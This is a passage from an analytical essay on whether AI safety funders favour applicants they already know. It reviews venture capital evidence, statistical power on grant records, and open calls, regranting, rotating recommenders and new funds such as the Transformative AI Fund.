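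The direction of cause is also uncertain. According to NBER's *The Geography of Venture Capital Expansion* (2009), a summary of the same research, the success rate of earlier venture investments in a region was one of the most important influences on how many venture capital offices it had. Similarly, AI safety funders may have opened offices near Berkeley because good researchers were already there, in which case grants would cluster near funders even if the funders' presence had no effect on who got money.

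These patterns may change with time. Metropolitics' *The Declining Significance of Proximity* cites several studies from the early 2000s that found local investments were the most common but predicted that investors would look further from home, partly because costs were lower there.

New airline routes are a better way to test the effect of distance, because they shorten the journey without changing the distance. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2014) used routes that cut the travel time between investors and companies they had already funded. When a direct flight opens between Boston and a town, a company there with a Boston investor becomes easier to visit, while a neighbouring company with a Chicago investor does not. If the first company then does better than its neighbour, a local boom is unlikely to be the reason, since it would have helped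 both.

The data covered nearly 23,000 startups and more than 3,000 venture capital firms over 30 years, according to MIT News. After a new direct flight route opened, the affected companies became more innovative and were more likely to be successful investments. Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed investors, and almost 90% said direct flights increased their contact with the companies and their managers.

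The study is strong evidence that being nearby helps after an investment. But the companies already had their money, so it cannot show that an easier journey would have helped them get it. At most, it suggests that location could indirectly affect who gets funded, even if each decision is fair. If a nearby AI safety grantee gets more advice and does better work as a result, that grantee's next application will be stronger on its merits, and a grantmaker who looked only at results would fund the grantee again.

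Both natural experiments also date from before video meetings became routine. A monthly video call with a grantee in Bangalore is about as easy for a grantmaker in San Francisco as one with a grantee in Oakland, so video has probably weakened the effect of flights on monitoring. Video seems less likely to replace the chances to meet that political scientists lost when their 2012 conference was cancelled, because people have to know of someone before they can arrange a call. But an investor or grantmaker who used to require a meeting in person can now give a first hearing to someone who cannot get a visa.

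### How venture capital differs from AI safety grantmaking

The biggest difference between venture capital and AI safety funding is the number of funders. Bernstein and colleagues' data include over 3,000 venture capital firms, whereas AI safety has a handful of large funders and depends heavily on one of them. An investor who overlooks a good company in Warsaw does little harm if 50 others might find it. If a grantmaker at Coefficient overlooks a good researcher in Warsaw, the researcher may have only a few other funders to approach, and some of them will ask what Coefficient thought.

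Venture capitalists also make money by finding people whom others have missed, which gives them a reason to look beyond their friends, but about half of the offices and funded companies were in three metropolitan areas. Grantmakers have no such reward. Even the paid evaluators on Lightcone Commons earn more by attracting donors, so finding a neglected project can reward them only indirectly, by improving their reputation. Many grantmakers want to find such projects because they care about the results, but a busy grantmaker who skips the search suffers no visible loss.

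Feedback on AI safety grants is also slower and vaguer. A venture capitalist eventually learns whether a company was acquired or went public, and the NIH can count citations. Citations would be a rough guide to technical AI safety research, though some influential work appears only on LessWrong, and there is no agreed measure for groups that advise governments. A grantmaker who overrates friends, or is too suspicious of them, may therefore not discover the mistake for years.

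Those three differences could make acquaintance matter more in AI safety than in venture capital, but others could make it matter less. Investors compete and may keep a promising lead to themselves, whereas grantmakers often pass applicants on to one another, so a distant applicant needs to impress only one of them. A $50,000 grant to an independent researcher also requires no board seat and few visits, which removes the main practical reason for holding distant applicants to a higher standard. And because funders don't expect repayment, they can accept a small loss on an unknown person to learn whether that person is good.

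NIH panels are the better comparison for technical research grants, because scientists on them judge other scientists without a profit motive. Venture capital is more useful for understanding grants to new organisations, where the funder is backing founders and may help run the project. Neither is much of a guide to grants for political advocacy.

### How large an advantage AI safety records could reveal

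Even if it opened all its files, an AI safety funder could not match the precision of Li's study, because it receives too few applications. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and funded 30% of them. If half of those applicants had a tie to a manager, and the two groups of 439 were equally good, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 6 percentage points between their success rates.

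An advantage of 0.7 points, the size Li found for one more permanent reviewer, would be too small to detect in such data. Detecting it reliably at the usual level of statistical significance would take about 135,000 applications, or more than 150 years' worth at that rate. An advantage of 10 points would probably show up within a year.

A few hundred application records are therefore enough to test the strongest complaints, such as the 2023 critic's claim that close ties to a funder are almost necessary, but not to settle whether a grantmaker gives acquaintances a slight benefit of the doubt. A finding of no difference would need a margin of error, because a fund could find no significant advantage for people its managers knew even if the true advantage were as large as 5 points.

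## What happened when funders tried to reach people they did not know

A funder can try a new way of finding applicants and then publish who applied, who received grants and where they live. This would take far fewer records than detecting a slight bias. Since 2022, AI safety funders have tried open calls, part-time grantmakers with their own budgets, rotating evaluators and public pitches. They have published much about the rules and the money, but very little about who benefited.

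### Open calls

Before Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 2025, it had looked for good projects it was missing. In an EA Forum discussion, Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new grantmaking team there, agreed that a shortage of staff had held back technical grants for a year or two. But he said the team had been surprised to find so "few excellent, shovel-ready" grants.

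If the search was thorough, strangers lost little, because there were few good projects to overlook. But Favaloro did not say how the team searched. If it asked researchers it already trusted, it would mostly have heard about people those researchers knew. "Shovel-ready" is also a hard standard for outsiders to meet, since someone who has never had a grant is unlikely to have a budget, a team and a legal entity ready. An open call was a better way to search, and Favaloro promised one in the same comment.

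Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, which a researcher in Bangalore could submit with little effort and which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. For a small grant, a fuller proposal and a short video call would probably be enough after that. The funder encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, partly because it wanted to learn how much demand there was.

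Open Philanthropy warned that its list of topics leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew, and it set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. An unknown person therefore had a better chance with a familiar idea than with an unfamiliar one.

Staff time limited the call too. In the original version of Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), staff hoped to decide within about two months of an application. They later counted the two months from the full proposal instead. When the call closed in April, they kept the form open until July for applicants they had asked to revise and resubmit, but warned that replies would be slower.

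The call was partly an experiment, but Coefficient does not seem to have published how many people applied, how many won or where they worked.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI, has published more about its Alignment Project, which funds similar research with £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every submission and shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a board then helped to choose 60 winners, at most 7.5% of applications.

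An open call can therefore reach well beyond Berkeley and London. But the institute's announcement gives the number of countries only for applicants, so it doesn't show whether the winners were as widely spread. The three projects it describes in detail come from a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, economists at Yale and MIT, and researchers at Stanford. The institute presumably chose impressive examples, but they suggest that such a call may most benefit people who are new to AI safety funders and already distinguished in another field.

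### Closing a call to look for founders

Coefficient Giving's other big open call, a *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, was open to anyone in any country. The first form was meant to take an hour, and staff expected to answer most applicants within a week. Those who got through then spent another two to six hours on a full proposal. Coefficient hoped to keep the form open indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026 to give staff more time for active grantmaking.

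Even while it was open, the call suited established applicants best. Coefficient preferred research leaders who had a track record and worked with an established institution. Its first grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, and it wanted people with smaller projects to try other funders first. Most unsuccessful applicants got no feedback. Coefficient advised existing grantees to contact the person who had handled their last grant.

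Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance team, had explained the thinking a few weeks earlier in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025). He wrote that Coefficient and other funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. His first example was policy work in important but neglected countries. So even a funder with a form open to every country was short of good proposals from many of them.

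One possible reason is that few people in those countries could do the work. Another is that capable people there never heard of the call, or saw the sums and the preference for a track record and decided not to apply. A count of applications by country would help separate these explanations, but Coefficient hasn't published one.

Muehlhauser's solution was to hire recruiters to look for founders. This could work better than an application form for people far away, since a recruiter can call someone in Jakarta who would never have applied, but the recruiter must first have heard of that person. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient job appeal from May 2026, says that recruiting also takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications, and that the team would rather have enough staff to do both.

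Much therefore depends on whom the recruiters know. In the comments on the appeal, a Coefficient manager named four grantmakers whom the team had hired early in their careers. A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Trainees who join Coefficient's technical team through the MATS programme spend their placement in the Bay Area, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Both facts make it more likely that these people's contacts overlap with those of existing grantmakers, though neither proves that they favour their friends.

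Alongside Project Tailwind, its 2026 public call for founders, Coefficient Giving has recruited talent scouts, offered a bounty for successful referrals, and planned pitch days with other organisations. The bounty could reward people who are already well connected, or it could pay someone in Nairobi to recommend a founder nobody in San Francisco has met. The outcome will depend on who hears about it.

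In the launch announcement, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety work argues that many people, especially staff at leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. Those staff are concentrated in San Francisco and London, which gives some idea of where Coefficient is looking.

The same announcement describes much faster decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and Coefficient approved its grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, so other mathematicians had in effect already vetted his ability, and an unknown applicant would probably wait longer. With fewer people checking each grant, the investigator's impression counts for more, including any impression formed before the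 application.

Applicants to open calls also risk the funder changing its mind. Applications to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting closed on 7 February 2026. By 25 February, Coefficient had decided to wind down its Forecasting Fund and expected to back fewer projects than it had announced. Someone with several funders can cope with that, but a newcomer who has spent their spare evenings on one application may not try again.

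### Regrantors and the people they know

The Future Fund, which gave away money from FTX, tried several methods at once in 2022 because it believed that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. According to the Future Fund (2022), it invited 21 regrantors for a first test and gave most of them between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. It was also less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because it wanted to back new things.

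Partway through the experiment, its grants and investments looked like this:

| Route | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call, more than 1,700 applications | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

Regrantors made almost two thirds of the grants, but the fund's staff directed 56% of the money. Delegating decisions gave many people small or medium-sized grants, while a few people still decided on the largest ones.

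The Future Fund accepted about 4% of open-call applications. Two people read each application, and the fund consulted at least two other experts on most of the grants it made. It also relied on more than a dozen outside advisers, and particularly thanked staff at Open Philanthropy. A new funder can therefore end up asking an established one about an applicant, as the adverse-selection argument recommends. FTX went bankrupt that November, before anyone could compare the results of the three kinds of grant.

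Manifund has run a smaller version every year since 2023, spending $5.2 million in total. Its favourite success is Timaeus, a research group that four regrantors funded with $143,000 in August 2023. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), this was the group's first funding. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* calculates that if donors could own shares in charities, the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million. This is a poor measure of what the first grant achieved, because Resolution is a new organisation led by another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, and Manifund picked its best case while raising money. The narrower claim that people with small budgets backed a new group months before larger funders did is more convincing.

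Whether regrantors backed strangers is a separate question. The usual objection to regranting is that regrantors come from inside the network, and much of Manifund's own material supports it. Many of its 2025 regrantors had already received Manifund grants (Manifund, 2025). Its wish list, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, includes Habryka and the well-known AI researcher Richard Ngo. Manifund has also suggested that regrantors find projects by asking friends or colleagues.

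The largest project Manifund's regrantors backed in 2025 was Forethought, an Oxford research group that received $365,000 from five of them. Neel Nanda gave $200,000 of this and wrote on Manifund that he had asked Forethought to apply. Forethought was well connected and raised the money through its connections, though not by being in the Bay Area.

There is some evidence against the objection. Joel Becker, an early regrantor, had thought his advantage was an unusually large professional network, but in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* he concluded that he had been "pretty wrong". Manifund's wish list also includes people with diverse networks. Making past grantees into regrantors can slowly extend funding to new networks, since a stranger who wins a grant one year may be able to fund their own acquaintances two years later.

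The objection is probably right about who regrantors are, but strangers can still gain from regranting if regrantors know different people. Nobody has published how much their circles overlap. Manifund is the easiest place to look because its grants are public and often come with comments, so a reader could check how often regrantors say they knew the grantee beforehand.

Public comments may also help grantees raise money from other funders. Manifund thinks that comments by two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, helped Timaeus raise money from SFF. The comments worked much like a private referral, except that any funder could read them.

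### Changing the evaluators or the topic

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spreads its decisions by inviting new recommenders for each round. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve. Three of the six returned in 2025, all on the two smaller tracks, and none of the recommenders named on the main track had been named in 2024. Several recommenders were anonymous each year, so the true overlap may be larger.

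The extra tracks brought in groups that the main panel passed over. Of the 88 recommendations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund published for 2025, 33 had support from the recommenders of only one track. These averaged about $166,000, compared with $525,000 for the rest, and made up 16% of the money. One was $30,000 for ALLFED, whose base in Alaska Habryka had counted against it in 2019. The other panels may not have known these groups, or may have known them well and disliked them, so the count shows only that a varied set of judges funds a wider range of groups.

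There is better evidence that SFF finds people whom Coefficient, the largest funder, does not know. Scott Alexander, who has been an SFF recommender, asked why SFF's temporary evaluators could manage what Coefficient found so hard. The Coefficient manager replied that he did not know many of the grantees in SFF's latest batch and had private information that made him doubtful about some of the others. SFF's evaluators may therefore sometimes have lacked information that Coefficient had.

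In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) went further, with separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, to support work that earlier rounds had tended to miss. Each round had $2–4 million and its own recommenders with relevant expertise. But SFF had no specialised Speculators, so a conservation group in Peru might have had to persuade one of the usual Speculators that it was worth considering before a panel of climate experts would assess it.

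SFF expected to announce the results of these rounds by the end of November and pay by March 2027. It does not seem to have published them yet. When it does, the number of recipients with no previous SFF funding would be more informative than the total.

Astralis Foundation instead chose a topic that would appeal to people outside the US. Its call, which closed on 23 October 2026, offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how "middle powers" could help make advanced AI safe. A policy researcher in Seoul or Ottawa has an advantage on this subject over someone in Berkeley.

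The people running the call are closer to the existing network. Hazell, formerly of Coefficient, drafted it with Oscar Delaney, and the six named advisers include Bengio. Astralis Foundation has no fixed list of middle powers, but the ten countries it gives as examples are all rich, so the call may help Canada more than Kenya. Under its eight-week target, the last decisions are due by 18 December.

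### Pitching in public

A stranger can also describe a project in public and hope that a funder notices. Arb, a small research firm, was raising money on Manifund for an overview of AI safety work in 2024 and had raised about $10,000 when Austin Chen mentioned the project in a forum post. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy read the post and replied that his organisation planned to recommend another $5,000.

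The pitch worked, but Open Philanthropy noticed it because a co-founder of Manifund had written about it. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a post by someone with no readers.

Putz then said that Arb could have applied through an open call his team was already running. Chen had vaguely known about the call but hadn't thought it was a fit. He believed Open Philanthropy wanted projects of $100,000 or more, the form would take between three hours and two days, and an answer would take three months. Putz replied that his team made many smaller grants, that the form would take much less than two days, and that Arb would probably have had an answer much sooner.

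If Chen, who runs a funding platform, had the wrong impression, someone outside the field could easily have it too. He suggested that Open Philanthropy list some example grants with their sizes and say how long the form takes. This would take almost no effort and would give strangers information that insiders can get by asking a friend.

The website grantmaking.ai tried to make public pitches routine. Its founders wrote in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that most opportunities are "behind insider networks". They responded with a public database of projects with reviewers' comments and a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. The number of applicants shows that many people want small grants, but testing the founders' claim about insider networks would require counting how many winners the reviewers already knew.

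### From the Long-Term Future Fund to the Transformative AI Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund had been the usual first place for small projects to apply since 2017, and had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained why it was closing in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* in August 2026. He wrote that many other funders now worked in AI safety and that the fund's managers thought other work was a better use of their time. Unlike Hazell, he did not think that a shortage of evaluators' hours was the field's main problem.

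Another reason, which bears more directly on strangers, is that some of the grants Parikh liked best, including grants to individuals and companies, were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider. A researcher with no institution is the sort of applicant who causes this difficulty, whether or not the manager knows them.

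The fund had about $3.7 million left. It set aside a quarter for the new Transformative AI Fund and the rest for existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. This put almost all the applicants who had agreed to share their forms in front of donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who expected to give $15–25 million in the first round.

Lightcone also waived its fees on the fund's money because Habryka helped run both. A reader welcomed this but said the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

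Parikh wanted to preserve a place where people with early projects could apply at any time "without needing an introduction", and this is the main purpose of the new Transformative AI Fund. The fund takes applications from anyone all year because, according to EA Funds, a funder that starts with its own list of needed projects will miss those nobody thought to ask for. The fund's head, Lowe Lundin, works on it full time and was hiring a second full-time grantmaker when it launched.

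Full-time staff could substantially help people without connections. If a quick reading ruled out half of the 878 applications from the old fund's busiest reported year, vetting the rest at Habryka's rate would take about 2,200 to 4,400 hours. Two full-time grantmakers together work perhaps 3,600 hours a year, so they could properly vet most applicants they did not know if they did little else.

The new method should depend less on acquaintance when people apply, and probably also when staff vet them. But EA Funds has not said how it will use references, how it will handle conflicts of interest or whether it will set money aside for people its staff don't know. A team of two also has fewer contacts than the old committee, and Lundin is already part of the field, having run AI grantmaking at Astralis. Money may be a tighter limit, since the fund started with about $1 million, enough for about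 24 grants of the old fund's average size.

EA Funds asks readers to judge it by its quarterly reports, and expects to publish the first by the end of 2026. It plans breakdowns by cause, grant size and impact, but has not mentioned any by location or by whether staff knew the applicant.

### Cost, speed and reach

| Programme | Applicant's first step | Time to a decision | Published evidence of reach |
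|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's technical call | 300 words | Aim: about two months after the full proposal | No counts |
| Coefficient's AI governance call | About an hour | Aim: up to six weeks before an investigation starts | No counts |
| UK Alignment Project | Initial proposal | No figure | More than 800 applicants in 42 countries, 60 winners |
| Future Fund's open call | Application | No figure | More than 1,700 applicants, 69 winners |
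| Manifund's regrantors | Public proposal, or an approach from a regrantor | Sometimes days | Names of winners |
| SFF | Application and a Speculator's approval | About five months in one reported case | Names of winners |
| Astralis's call | Under an hour | Aim: eight weeks | Decisions still due |
| Grantmaking.ai round | Short public application | Aim: weeks | 581 applicants, 33 winners |
| Transformative AI Fund | Application at any time | No target yet | First report due by the end of 2026 |

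Funders can miss the targets marked "aim". The SFF figure comes from Chen, who reported a five-month wait for a $90,000 grant to Manifund and said that earlier years had taken two or three months. Coefficient's 12 days for Tsimerman is also an actual time, but Coefficient chose to mention it, so it may not be typical.

An open call takes funders little time per applicant but much more per grant. If each of the Future Fund's two readers spent 15 minutes on every application, first readings would have taken about 850 hours, or half an hour per applicant and 12 hours per grant. Active grantmakers avoid reading applications they would reject, but they spend more time on each founder and none on people whom nobody thinks of.

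Regranting seems to use the least paid staff time per grant. Manifund reports 234 grants in 2025 with one full-time employee. It lists 226 grants and about 70 staff for Coefficient, whose grants were far larger and needed more checking. These figures are rough, and Manifund's total covers more than regranting. Much of the saving comes from regrantors doing the vetting themselves, which is quick when they already know the person but harder to do quickly for a stranger.

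Three of the programmes have published how many people applied and how many won, and their success rates ran from about 4% to 7.5%. None has published how many winners were strangers to the people who chose them. A funder could find out by asking applicants on its form where they live and which of its evaluators they have met.
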